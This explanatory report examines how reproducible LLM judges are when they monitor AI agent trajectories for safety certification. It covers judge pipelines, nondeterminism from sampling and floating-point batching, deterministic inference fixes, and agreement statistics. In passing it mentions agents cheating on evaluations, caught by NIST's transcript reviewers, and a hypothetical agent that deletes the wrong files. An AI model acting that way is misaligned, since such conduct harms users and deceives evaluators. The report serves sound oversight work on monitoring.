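# Reproducibility of language model monitors and the certification of AI agents

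## Language model monitors, certificates and the meaning of reproducibility

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. It plans, runs commands or calls other tools, reads the results and continues. To check whether the agent behaved safely, someone has to read its *trajectory*, the full record of one run, including the instructions, messages, tool calls and tool results. A second language model, called an *LLM monitor* (LLM stands for large language model), now often does this. It receives the trajectory and a *policy*, the written rules it has to apply, and returns a *verdict*, usually "safe" or "unsafe". A monitor that reads the trajectory after the run has ended is called a *judge*.

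Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) point out in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* that agent safety benchmarks use the verdicts of language model judges as a proxy for the truth, and that model rankings and deployment decisions rely on those benchmarks. An organisation that certifies an agent can rely on such verdicts too. But a judge can label a trajectory "safe" on one run and "unsafe" on the next, so the certificate's value depends partly on whether the judge would give the same verdicts again.

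### From trajectory to verdict

The raw record of a run includes prompts, model responses, reasoning text, tool calls, terminal output, timestamps and error codes, according to *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), a guide by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), its US counterpart and several research groups. Software has to convert all this into text before a judge model can process it.

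The documentation of one such tool, Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, works through an example with a two-message conversation in which a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's WiFi and the assistant declines. The software numbers the messages and places them between lines that mark the beginning and end of the transcript. It then adds a question about whether the assistant refused the request, with instructions to explain the answer by message number and finish with the word ANSWER followed by yes or no. The judge model replies with a short explanation that cites the second message, and a last line with "yes". The software extracts that line and stores the value "true" with the explanation and a link to the message.

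The judge model produces its reply one *token* at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, the scores become probabilities, and a component called the decoder picks one token (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). The *temperature* setting controls how far the pick may stray from the most likely token. At zero, the decoder always takes the top-scoring token, but replies can still differ because the scores can shift slightly with conditions on the server.

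The assessor also chooses which model answers. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model with its own identifier. An *alias* is a model name that the provider can point to a newer snapshot, so an assessor who calls a judge by its alias in March and again in June may be using two different snapshots.

For a safety judgement the question changes and the policy goes into the prompt. Weng and colleagues write the procedure as a function,

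$$v = J(\pi, \tau) \in \{\text{SAFE}, \text{UNSAFE}\},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\tau$ the trajectory and $J$ the judge. The notation is compact, and a good deal sits inside $J$: the model, the prompt template, the temperature, the software that prepares the record and the software that parses the reply. Any of these can change $v$. The default settings of Meridian Labs' scanner, for instance, remove system messages (the operator's standing instructions to the agent) before the judge model receives the transcript. An assessor who wants to know whether the agent broke one of those instructions has to change the default or supply the instructions some other way.

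Judges can also fail to return a usable verdict. Weng and colleagues asked their judges for a verdict in JSON, a structured text format, and allowed two retries when a reply would not parse. Parsing failures still left only 245 of 300 test items usable with one judge, Gemini-3-Flash. Dubois and colleagues found that judge models sometimes continued the agent's task instead of grading it, so they advise stating the grading task explicitly and clearly marking where the transcript starts and ends.

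Some monitors combine several models. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation built to catch agents cheating on evaluations. Three reviewer models each receive a rubric, the transcript and background such as the intended solution to the task. Each returns the kinds of cheating it detected, with a confidence from 1 to 10. The center reported detections whose average confidence was 5 or more, so the result for one transcript depends on three models and a cut-off that people chose.

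### Finished runs, live runs and the reasons for using a model

A monitor can also work while the agent is still running. It then has only the record up to the current step, and if the operator wants it to block harmful actions, it has to answer before the next action takes effect. A judge has the complete record and no such deadline, so the assessor can run the judge again, try a second model, or hand a disputed case to a person. Some questions require the complete record. Dubois and colleagues gave their refusal detector entire transcripts because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. Assessors who test an agent before certification work with finished records, so they use a judge.

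People use models for this work mainly because there is too much to read. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* summarises a study in which agents built on nine models attempted 71 cybersecurity tasks. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports that each model attempted each task ten times, which gives 6,390 transcripts, many longer than 10,000 words. If only half were that long, those alone would contain about 32 million words and take more than 2,000 hours to read at 250 words a minute. NIST calls manual review of every transcript infeasible at the scale of its own evaluations.

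Searching for keywords costs even less, but it misses too much. When Dubois and colleagues searched for refusals with "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry", they found a few but missed others because models phrase refusals in different ways. Cost and speed also affect the choice of judge model. Weng and colleagues used four small, inexpensive models in their main experiment because they considered the largest models too slow and costly for automated pipelines.

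### The parts of a certificate

In a certificate, an issuer vouches to others that something has a certain property. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that reports on AI audits follow a standard structure covering scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They want auditors to be independent of the company. They also want findings to state the conditions under which they are valid and to lapse when a key assumption stops holding, because an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Their proposal concerns audits of whole companies, but a certificate for a single agent raises the same questions of what the issuer examined, how the issuer reached the conclusion and how long it holds.

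Suppose an assessor runs an agent once on each of 1,000 test tasks, and an LLM judge labels every trajectory safe or unsafe. The assessor has decided beforehand to issue a certificate if the judge labels no more than 20 trajectories unsafe. The judge labels 18 unsafe.

| Part of the certificate | In the example |
|---|---|
| Claim | On tasks of the tested kind, the agent behaves unsafely at most 2% of the time |
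| Scope | A named version of the agent, its tools and permissions, the kind of task, the policy |
| Evidence | 1,000 trajectories and 1,000 verdicts |
| Decision rule | Pass if at most 20 verdicts are "unsafe" |
| Issuer | The assessor, who discloses any financial ties to the developer |
| Period of validity | Twelve months, or until the developer changes the agent's model or tools |

The claim is about the agent, but the decision is based on a count of the judge's labels. If the assessor runs the same 1,000 stored trajectories through the same judge again and gets 22 "unsafe" verdicts, the agent now fails, although it has done nothing new. Under any scheme, a reader of the certificate would want to know how likely that is.

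### Repeatability, reproducibility and validity

Laboratories have long faced the same difficulty with their instruments, and measurement science has settled terms for it. The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology [JCGM], 2012) defines *repeatability* as agreement between results when the same or similar objects are measured repeatedly over a short time, with the same procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location. *Reproducibility* is agreement between results when the locations, operators and measuring systems differ. JCGM adds that a specification should list, as far as practical, which conditions changed and which stayed the same.

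According to ISO 5725-1, *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results*, a method's results vary least under repeatability conditions and most under reproducibility conditions. Intermediate conditions, in which only some factors vary, fall between these extremes.

For an LLM judge, repeatability conditions mean applying the same snapshot, policy, prompt, settings and parser to the same stored trajectory at about the same time. Weng and colleagues ran identical prompts three times at temperature zero and measured the *flip rate*, the chance that two runs on the same item give different verdicts. It ranged from 0.7% to 6.8% across five judges. At those rates, between 7 and 68 of the 1,000 verdicts in the example would differ from one pass to the next. However, the rates depend on the mix of cases, and the researchers deliberately made half of their sample from one benchmark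 ambiguous, although ambiguous cases make up only about a tenth of that benchmark. When a judge runs on a provider's servers, the assessor can hold only some of the conditions fixed and must trust the provider to keep the rest the same.

Replacing the judge model tests reproducibility. Given identical items, pairs of judges in the same study agreed 63% to 88% of the time, so switching judges could change 120 to 370 of the 1,000 labels. Calling the same model again a month later would also test reproducibility, and might change far fewer labels. JCGM's advice to list the changed conditions matters because "the verdicts were 95% reproducible" could refer to either test.

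*Validity* is whether the verdict is right, and a repeatable verdict can still be wrong. In one of Weng and colleagues' cases, an agent correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge wrongly labelled the trajectory "unsafe", and did so again in three identical reruns. The researchers then moved an exception clause to the front of the policy without altering its content. The verdict changed to "safe", although the clause had no bearing on the case.

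The nearest term in ISO 5725-1 is *trueness*, the closeness between the average of many results and an accepted reference value. Averaging over reruns reduces random error but not consistent error. A judge's reference values usually come from human labels, and people also disagree about hard cases.

The terms borrowed from metrology do not fit perfectly. JCGM calls properties without magnitude, such as the colour of a paint sample, *nominal* and says that measurement does not apply to them. "Safe" and "unsafe" are nominal labels, so calling a judge a measuring instrument is an analogy. ISO 5725-1 also covers only results on a continuous scale.

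ISO's technical report *Statistical analysis for evaluating the precision of binary measurement methods* (2021) provides direct counterparts for yes/no results. *Accordance* is the probability that two results from the same laboratory are identical, and *concordance* is the probability that two results from different laboratories are identical. In one example, ten laboratories each tested five times for the bacterium *Listeria monocytogenes*. Eight detected it every time and two detected it in three tests out of five, which gives an accordance of 0.88 and a concordance of about 0.85. If each judge takes the place of a laboratory, the flip rate is one minus accordance. ISO uses sensitivity and specificity to describe how often yes/no results are correct. For a judge, these are the share of unsafe trajectories it flags and the share of safe ones it passes.

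### Variation in the agent and variation in the judge

The variation described so far comes from repeated readings of one trajectory, but the agent's behavior also varies between runs. Hydari and Iqbal describe how a small difference in sampled tokens can lead to a different tool call, which returns a different result and so changes every later step. A coding agent given the same bug twice may open different files and write a different fix. Databases and web pages also change and connections time out, which no model setting can prevent. If the assessor runs the agent on the 1,000 tasks again, it will produce 1,000 new trajectories, and some tasks that had safe trajectories before may now have unsafe ones.

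The certificate is partly about this kind of variation. An agent that deletes the wrong files in one run out of ten has a defect that the assessor needs to find. Variation in the judge is measurement error and gives no information about the agent. With only one run and one verdict per task, the assessor cannot separate the two.

An assessor can separate the judge's inconsistency from the agent's by storing each trajectory and having the judge read it twice, but not by comparing fresh runs alone. Suppose that an agent behaves unsafely in 10% of its runs on a certain task, and that the judge flags an unsafe trajectory with probability 0.9 and a safe one with probability 0.02, independently at each reading. A fresh run then receives an "unsafe" verdict with probability 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108, and two fresh runs receive different verdicts with probability 2 × 0.108 × 0.892, or about 19%.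 When the judge reads the same stored trajectory twice, the two verdicts differ in about 5% of cases on average. The judge's inconsistency therefore accounts for about 5 of the 19 percentage points, and the agent's for the other 14.

The calculation assumes that the judge's errors are random. If the judge misreads a certain kind of trajectory the same way every time, those errors add nothing to the 5%, and only a comparison with trusted labels will reveal them.

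The judge's variation should in principle be easier to control than the agent's. Sampling, server conditions, prompt assembly and reply parsing can affect both. But a judge that works from a stored record and uses no tools does not interact with a changing environment, and the assessor can give it exactly the same text as often as necessary.

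## Why identical inputs produce different outputs

A judge run twice on the same stored trajectory can produce different outputs because of random token sampling or small shifts in the token scores. An assessor can turn off random sampling with one setting. The shifts come from the way processors add numbers, and removing them requires special software that usually runs somewhat slower.

### Random sampling and what a seed fixes

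Engineers call the model's raw score for a token a *logit*. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. Hydari and Iqbal give an example with four candidate tokens whose logits are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top token has a probability of 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.45 at temperature 2, so a higher temperature makes the other three more likely to be chosen.

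To sample a token, the decoder lays the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1, draws a random number in that range, and takes the token whose segment contains it. At temperature 1, the segments in the example end at about 0.64, 0.84, 0.98 and 1, so a draw of 0.70 selects the second token. The decoder samples a judge's verdict the same way. If "safe" has a probability of 0.9 at that point and "unsafe" has 0.1, two independent draws give different verdicts 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time.

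The random numbers come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that always produces the same sequence from the same starting value, the *seed*. Setting the seed fixes the random numbers, but the segments can still differ between runs. If the first segment ends at 0.637 in one run and at 0.641 in another, a random number of 0.639 selects a different token in each.

The server also has to give a request the same random draws each time, which is difficult when it processes many requests at once and takes random numbers from a shared sequence. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this in *CoRun* by attaching a separate generator state to each request. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used open-source program for running language models on servers. Seeded outputs stayed the same when all neighbouring requests used ordinary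 temperature sampling, but changed in all 20 test cases in which one neighbour used a different decoding method. Some commercial providers also offer a seed setting, but Hydari and Iqbal note that they may promise only best-effort reproducibility, because changes to their infrastructure can alter the result.

### Temperature zero and the order of additions

At temperature zero the decoder makes no random draws, so identical requests should produce identical text. The best-known test of this appears in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 texts were identical for the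 first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in *floating-point* formats, which keep a limited number of significant digits, and they round after each addition. Suppose a format keeps three digits:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1000 + 4 \;\to\; 1000$$

$$1000 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1000 + 8 \;\to\; 1010$$

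In the first line, 1004 rounds to 1000 twice, so both fours are lost. In the second, the fours are added to each other first, and their sum is large enough to change the rounded result. A logit is computed from a very large number of such sums, so its last digits depend on the order in which the processor adds.

Language models mostly run on graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out thousands of calculations at once. A common explanation for why the order of addition changes between runs is that the GPU adds each result as soon as it is ready, and the calculations don't always finish in the same order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes the paper's wording and disputes it.

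The lab calls this the "concurrency + floating point" hypothesis. Its main evidence against the hypothesis is that multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gave bit-for-bit identical results. The order in which processor cores finish affects a sum only if the program uses an *atomic add*, in which each core adds to a shared total as soon as it is ready. The GPU programs that compute a language model's output, called *kernels*, normally avoid this. Either one core does a whole sum, or several cores compute partial sums and the kernel combines them in a fixed order. A server that receives the same set of requests twice will therefore return the same outputs twice. But a user controls only their own request, and the others differ each time.

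The lab's account is right about the usual cause, but it does not cover every kernel. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt four times at temperature zero, with no other requests running, on an H100, a common data-centre GPU. They got two or three different texts with the default software for the attention operation, and identical texts when they switched that software off. An assessor who runs a judge on a private machine, one request at a time, still has to check that it gives the same output for the same input.

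### From server load to a different token

A GPU can process many requests in almost the same time as one, so a server combines requests that arrive together into a *batch*. The batch grows when more people use the service. Requests also join and leave the batch between tokens, so its size can change several times during a single reply.

Kernels divide their work according to batch size. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a GPU that has two cores and a request that needs the sum of four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. If the request is alone, using one core would leave the other idle, so the kernel splits the sum between them and computes $(a+b)+(c+d)$. If there are four requests, both cores have enough work, so each takes whole requests and adds the numbers in order, as $a+b+c+d$. The two results can differ in the last digit, so other users' requests can change a result even though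 no data passes between requests.

Rounding errors usually don't change which token is chosen, because the top token leads by far more than the error. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Yuan and colleagues give an example from two answers to the same question. In one, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In the other, "have" led "know" by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the decoder picked a different word. Qi and colleagues traced a similar flip to a single logit that moved from 24.625 to 24.5. This was the smallest change possible in that range in BF16, the 16-bit format that most servers use, because neighbouring values there are 0.125 apart.

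Once two runs differ in one token, the model continues each from a different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load, with 512 tokens per reply. The two versions of a reply typically agreed for hundreds of tokens. After the first mismatch, they almost never matched again for more than a few tokens.

Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each prompt 50 times in batches of 2 to 16 requests, using four models and four types of GPU, and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens changed. About 90% of these probabilities changed by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% changed by as much as 5%. Probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8 changed most, while those near 0 or 1 hardly changed. The pattern was nearly the same for every model and GPU.

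The softmax formula explains the pattern. With only two candidates, the probability of the first depends on the gap between their logits, and a small change $\delta$ in that gap changes the probability $p$ by about

$$\Delta p \approx p(1-p)\,\delta.$$

A logit change of 0.125 therefore moves a probability of 0.5 by about 3 percentage points, but a probability of 0.99 by only about 0.1 percentage points. Fu and colleagues confirmed that the logits varied by similar amounts at all probabilities. They suggest that an evaluator may be able to estimate how sensitive a reply is from one run, by looking for tokens that had an almost equally probable alternative.

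A judge's verdict on a clear case should therefore be stable if the model gives it straight away. But many judges write an explanation first, and a near-tie anywhere in the explanation can change the text that leads up to the verdict. Fu and colleagues expect shorter replies to vary less for the same reason.

Even so, a model's final answer changes less often than its wording. Xin and colleagues gave two models 1,319 school mathematics problems at temperature zero under three levels of server load. The wording changed on 790 problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B and on 484 with Llama-3.1-70B, but the final answer changed on only 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%). These rates are similar to the flip rates that Weng and colleagues measured for judges at temperature zero. An agent's actions can change too. When Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that called for a software tool, the composition of the batch changed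 the tool call in two.

### Expert routing, hardware and number precision

Many recent models use a *mixture of experts*, in which a small component called a router sends each token to a few of many specialised subnetworks. Hydari and Iqbal stress that the same input in the same batch can always take the same route, so routing is not random. But the router picks the experts with the highest scores, so a tiny rounding difference can decide a near-tie between two experts, just as it can between two tokens. The token then passes through a different subnetwork, which can change the result by much more than the original rounding difference. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) showed experimentally that small, meaningless noise alters routing choices, and that some layers are much more sensitive to it than others. Those experiments do not establish how often ordinary rounding has this effect on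 a busy server.

The number of GPUs can also affect the output. When a model is too big for one GPU, operators split it across several, and each computes part of a sum, so two GPUs group the numbers differently from four. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) points out that making the kernels insensitive to batch size does not remove this difference. The paper proposes a method that fixes one order of addition within and across GPUs, and its intended uses include language models that act as judges.

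How much the order of addition affects a result depends on the number format. The 16-bit format BF16 stores 7 bits for the fractional digits of a number, FP16 (also 16-bit) stores 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 stores 23. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. If the processor adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just over half that step, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1.0 one at a time, the total rounds back down to 1 each time. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

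Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on whole replies by running four models at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. On 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of one reasoning model's replies differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. On AIME 2024, a smaller set of competition problems, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across configurations in BF16 and zero in FP32.

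AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points and the 9-point deviation amounts to about three problems. On the larger set, the deviation was 1 point. The model also wrote very long chains of reasoning, which give near-ties more chances to occur. For the two models that did not reason at length, the deviation on AIME was below 2 points.

Using small batches does not reliably avoid the problem. Fu and colleagues repeated a prompt alongside other requests on one GPU and found that probabilities varied more in larger batches. Yuan and colleagues instead measured how much the probabilities changed with the number of GPUs, and found more variation in smaller batches.

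Number formats with fewer than 16 bits can create another way for one user's request to affect another user's output. Xin and colleagues explain that some servers using an 8-bit format, FP8, choose one scaling factor for all the numbers in a batch. One request can then change how the server rounds the numbers for every other request in the batch, even if the server does every sum in the same order.

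### Repairs and their costs

A kernel is *batch-invariant* if a request's result does not depend on the other requests in the batch. Thinking Machines Lab achieved this by rewriting the three operations in its model that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention. Its matrix multiplication kernel divides the work the same way for every batch size. Attention was harder because it combines information from all the earlier tokens in a text and would be slow if the work were not split. An ordinary kernel might split 1,000 earlier tokens into four blocks of 250 at one load and into a different number of blocks at another. The lab's kernel always splits them into three blocks of 256 and one of 232.

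With these kernels, all 1,000 Feynman texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 42 seconds, compared with 26 with the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang adopted the approach later the same month, and vLLM, another widely used serving program, now has a similar mode.

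One drawback is that a single request for a repeatable result can slow the whole batch. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 845 tokens a second for ten requests and 931 with an ordinary eleventh request. When the eleventh request needed a repeatable result, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels and the total dropped to about 415, which they report as a 56% fall.

Their alternative, LLM-42, lets the server generate tokens in the usual fast way and checks them afterwards. The same model processes a few dozen tokens at a time again in a batch of fixed shape, so that the additions are always done in the same order. If the tokens match, the server releases them to the user. If one differs, LLM-42 keeps the tokens before it, replaces it with the token from the check, and generates the rest again. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the check,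 because small differences in them could affect later tokens. More than half of the requests needed no correction. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens a second.

Other methods keep the fast kernels and control the conditions they run under. CoRun processes each prompt alone and then pads every batch to the same size with dummy entries, which keeps the order of additions the same. Detent is based on the observation that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that outputs change when the server switches between kernels as the load changes. It fixes the few values that determine which kernel the server uses and tunes them in advance for the expected traffic.

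Computing in FP32 makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely decide a near-tie, even though the order of additions can still vary. Yuan and colleagues also built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of replies differed between configurations.

| Method | Measured cost | Measured by |
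|---|---|---|
| SGLang's deterministic mode, one mid-sized model | 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second | Gond and colleagues |
| Batch-invariant kernels, very large models | Up to 74% lower throughput | Zhao and colleagues |
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, four GPUs | 1.67 to 10.3 times the usual time per token | Xin and colleagues |
| CoRun | 32.6 milliseconds for one decoding step instead of 19.4 | Zhao and colleagues |
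| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times the usual time per token | Xin and colleagues |
| FP32 throughout | About twice the memory and time of BF16 | Yuan and colleagues |

The performance overhead varies so much because the groups used different models, hardware and traffic, and each group that built a system compared it with rival systems. LLM-42's results depend particularly on the workload. Xin and colleagues found that its typical response time was four to five times Detent's when every request had to be repeatable. They had adapted LLM-42 to newer software, but their version came within 1.1% of the original in the main speed check.

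An assessor with a dedicated server for judging wants every verdict to be repeatable, so they gain little from making only some requests repeatable. Speed also matters less than it does for a chatbot because nobody is waiting for each reply, so doubling the computing time to judge 1,000 stored trajectories may be acceptable. A commercial provider with mixed traffic has much more reason to care about the extra computing time, and an assessor who uses that provider's judge model cannot install different kernels on the provider's servers.

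Xin and colleagues guarantee identical output only when the model and hardware arrangement are the same and the settings are fixed. Under these conditions, a second party could recompute a judge's reply and check whether it matches the original exactly.

### The objection to determinism

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that making a language model deterministic hides the information an evaluator most needs. A model defines a probability distribution over possible replies, and a deterministic run shows only one of them. If a dangerous reply has a low probability, the run will probably miss it, and repeating the run will give the same result. A judge that gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.4 on a borderline trajectory will output "safe" every time at temperature zero, so its flip rate will be zero and the evaluator won't see that the case was close.

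Even a deterministic system's choice of reply can be arbitrary. Xin and colleagues ran the same mathematics problems with Detent and with SGLang's deterministic mode, each of which produces the same text at any load. Their texts can differ from each other because the two systems use different kernels. Under heavy load, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 94.16% with one and 93.63% with the other, a gap small enough to be chance. Neither system's output is the correct one, because when two possible next tokens are nearly tied, the choice between them depends on the order of addition that an engineer chose.

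Joshi and colleagues support their case with an experiment on 17 models. They compared accuracy on standard language tests and on reworded versions of the same questions, using either one reply at temperature zero or a majority vote over ten sampled replies. Claude, for example, kept 85% to 91% of its original accuracy with sampling and 79% to 82% at temperature zero. But some of the advantage may come from voting, since the experiment compares ten replies with one. It also tests only temperature zero, so it provides little evidence about batch-invariant kernels.

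With batch-invariant software, replies sampled at temperatures above zero are repeatable if the seed is fixed. Each seed gives one reply, and different seeds show the spread. Xin and colleagues sampled 512 replies at temperature 1 with each of three models, and every reply was bit-for-bit identical when they reran it in different batches. An auditor could have a judge model read a borderline trajectory with 100 different seeds, find that about 40 of the verdicts are "unsafe", and still reproduce any one of them. Without batch invariance, the auditor would get a similar spread but might be unable to recreate the reply behind a disputed verdict.

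The two sides disagree less than the title of *Stochastic CHAOS* suggests. Joshi and colleagues accept that exact repeatability is valuable for debugging, regression testing and some audits, but they object to making it the default. For most purposes they prefer *distributional reproducibility*, meaning that the proportions of different outcomes stay stable even if individual replies vary. Hydari and Iqbal likewise recommend seeded runs to diagnose problems and repeated runs to measure how a deployed system behaves.

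The objection is stronger for the agent, because the assessor needs to find its rare failures. If the agent deletes the wrong files in one run out of ten, as in the earlier example, a test with a single fixed seed has a 90% chance of missing the defect, and repeating that test only gives the same result. Testing with thirty different seeds would reduce the chance to about 4%. If the assessor also freezes the files and tools that the agent works with, the developer can use the seeds that led to a deletion to replay those failures step by step.

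## Measures of a monitor's reliability

An assessor who cannot remove a judge's variation can still measure it by running the judge repeatedly on the same stored trajectories. Several measures are common, and the same judge can look reliable by one and unreliable by another, especially when unsafe verdicts are rare.

### Flip rate and wavering trajectories

A trajectory's flip rate depends on the probability $q$ of its less common verdict. Two runs disagree when one returns that verdict and the other does not:

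$$\text{flip rate} = 2q(1-q)$$

The result is zero if the judge always returns the same verdict and 50% if the two verdicts are equally likely.

An assessor does not know $q$ and has to estimate the flip rate from reruns. If $a$ of $R$ runs return "unsafe", then $a(R-a)$ of the $R(R-1)/2$ pairs of runs disagree. With two "unsafe" verdicts in ten runs, 16 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 36%. The judge's overall flip rate is the average of these rates over all trajectories.

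The overall flip rate does not show whether a judge's verdicts change occasionally on many trajectories or often on a few. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) therefore also reports the share of items on which the verdict ever changes and the flip rate among those items. Multiplying the two gives the overall flip rate. In one experiment, a judge compared pairs of chatbot answers ten times each. Its verdict changed on 12.5% of the pairs, and the flip rate among those pairs was 39.6%, which gives an overall flip rate of 4.94%.

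The share of wavering trajectories and the flip rate among them both depend on the number of runs. A trajectory that the judge calls unsafe 5% of the time has a 14% chance of producing a disagreement in three runs and a 40% chance in ten, so the share of wavering trajectories grows as the assessor adds runs. With exactly three runs and two possible verdicts, every wavering trajectory splits two to one, so the flip rate among them is two thirds for any judge. The expected value of the overall flip rate does not depend on the number of runs, which makes it the better figure for comparing studies.

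### Different definitions of "flip rate"

Some studies define the flip rate differently. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran two judges 50 times on each of 29 questions and defined the flip rate as the share of runs that differ from the majority verdict. For a trajectory with eight "safe" verdicts and two "unsafe" ones, this definition gives 20%, while the pairwise definition gives 36%. With many reruns, Yagubyan's flip rate approaches $q$ and the pairwise rate approaches $2q(1-q)$, so the pairwise rate can be almost twice as large.

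Yagubyan found an average of 13.6% and concludes that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun. The true share is probably higher, because if each question splits between two outcomes, a second run would differ from the first between 13.6% and about 24% of the time. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the 13.6% may include the effect of order as well as random variation.

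*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a "position flip rate", the share of items on which a judge's verdict changes when the two answers swap places. A judge that always preferred the first answer would have a position flip rate of 100%, but would never change its verdict on an identical rerun.

The definition depends on what the experimenter changed between the two readings and on whether the percentage counts pairs of runs, single runs or items. The number of possible verdicts also limits how high the percentage can go. With two verdicts, at most half of the runs can differ from the majority, but 56% did on Yagubyan's least stable question, which was possible because the judge could also answer "tie".

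### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of trajectories that receive the same verdict in two runs, which is one minus the flip rate. It is high for any judge that nearly always returns "safe", because two such runs would mostly match even if each picked its few "unsafe" trajectories at random. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

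Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement, $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of "unsafe" verdicts in the two runs. Kappa is 1 if the runs always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. According to *AdversaBench* (2026), researchers usually call values above 0.8 strong and values from 0.6 to 0.8 moderate.

Kappa compares two sets of verdicts. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of runs and tolerates missing verdicts, which is useful when some of the judge's replies do not parse:

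$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

If no verdicts are missing, the observed disagreement $D_o$ is the flip rate. The expected disagreement $D_e$ is the chance that two verdicts drawn at random from the whole collection differ. Alpha therefore measures how much less often the judge's verdicts on the same trajectory differ than they would if verdicts were unrelated to trajectories.

### When unsafe verdicts are rare

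Suppose a judge reads 1,000 stored trajectories twice. Each run flags 10 as unsafe, but only 5 trajectories are the same in both.

| | Second run: unsafe | Second run: safe |
|---|---|---|
| First run: unsafe | 5 | 5 |
| First run: safe | 5 | 985 |

The runs agree on 990 trajectories, so raw agreement is 99.0%. Chance alone would produce $0.01^2 + 0.99^2$, or 98.02%, which gives

$$\kappa = \frac{0.9900 - 0.9802}{1 - 0.9802} \approx 0.49.$$

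Alpha is almost identical. Half of each run's unsafe verdicts do not recur in the other run, which the 99.0% agreement does not show. Agreement would still have been 99.0% if the second run had flagged nothing, but kappa would have been zero. If each run had flagged 500 trajectories, with the same ten disagreements, kappa would have been 0.98.

The two runs gave the same number of unsafe verdicts, and an assessor who allows up to 20 would pass the agent on either run. The disagreement between runs matters when someone acts on individual verdicts. An investigator who reads only the trajectories that the first run flagged will miss the five that only the second run flagged, and possibly others that neither run flagged. If the set contained 20 borderline trajectories and the judge flagged each of them half the time, two runs would on average flag ten each, share five, and both miss five. But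 five clear violations that the judge always flags, plus 500 trajectories that it flags 1% of the time each, would produce nearly the same table. The assessor needs more reruns to tell these situations apart.

In practice, a judge can have high agreement and a low alpha. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, gave six judges the same chatbot responses in six languages. On responses that mostly gave advice in fields such as finance, one judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was only 0.09. Another judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave every response the same safety label, so its agreement was 100% and its alpha was undefined because the expected disagreement was zero.

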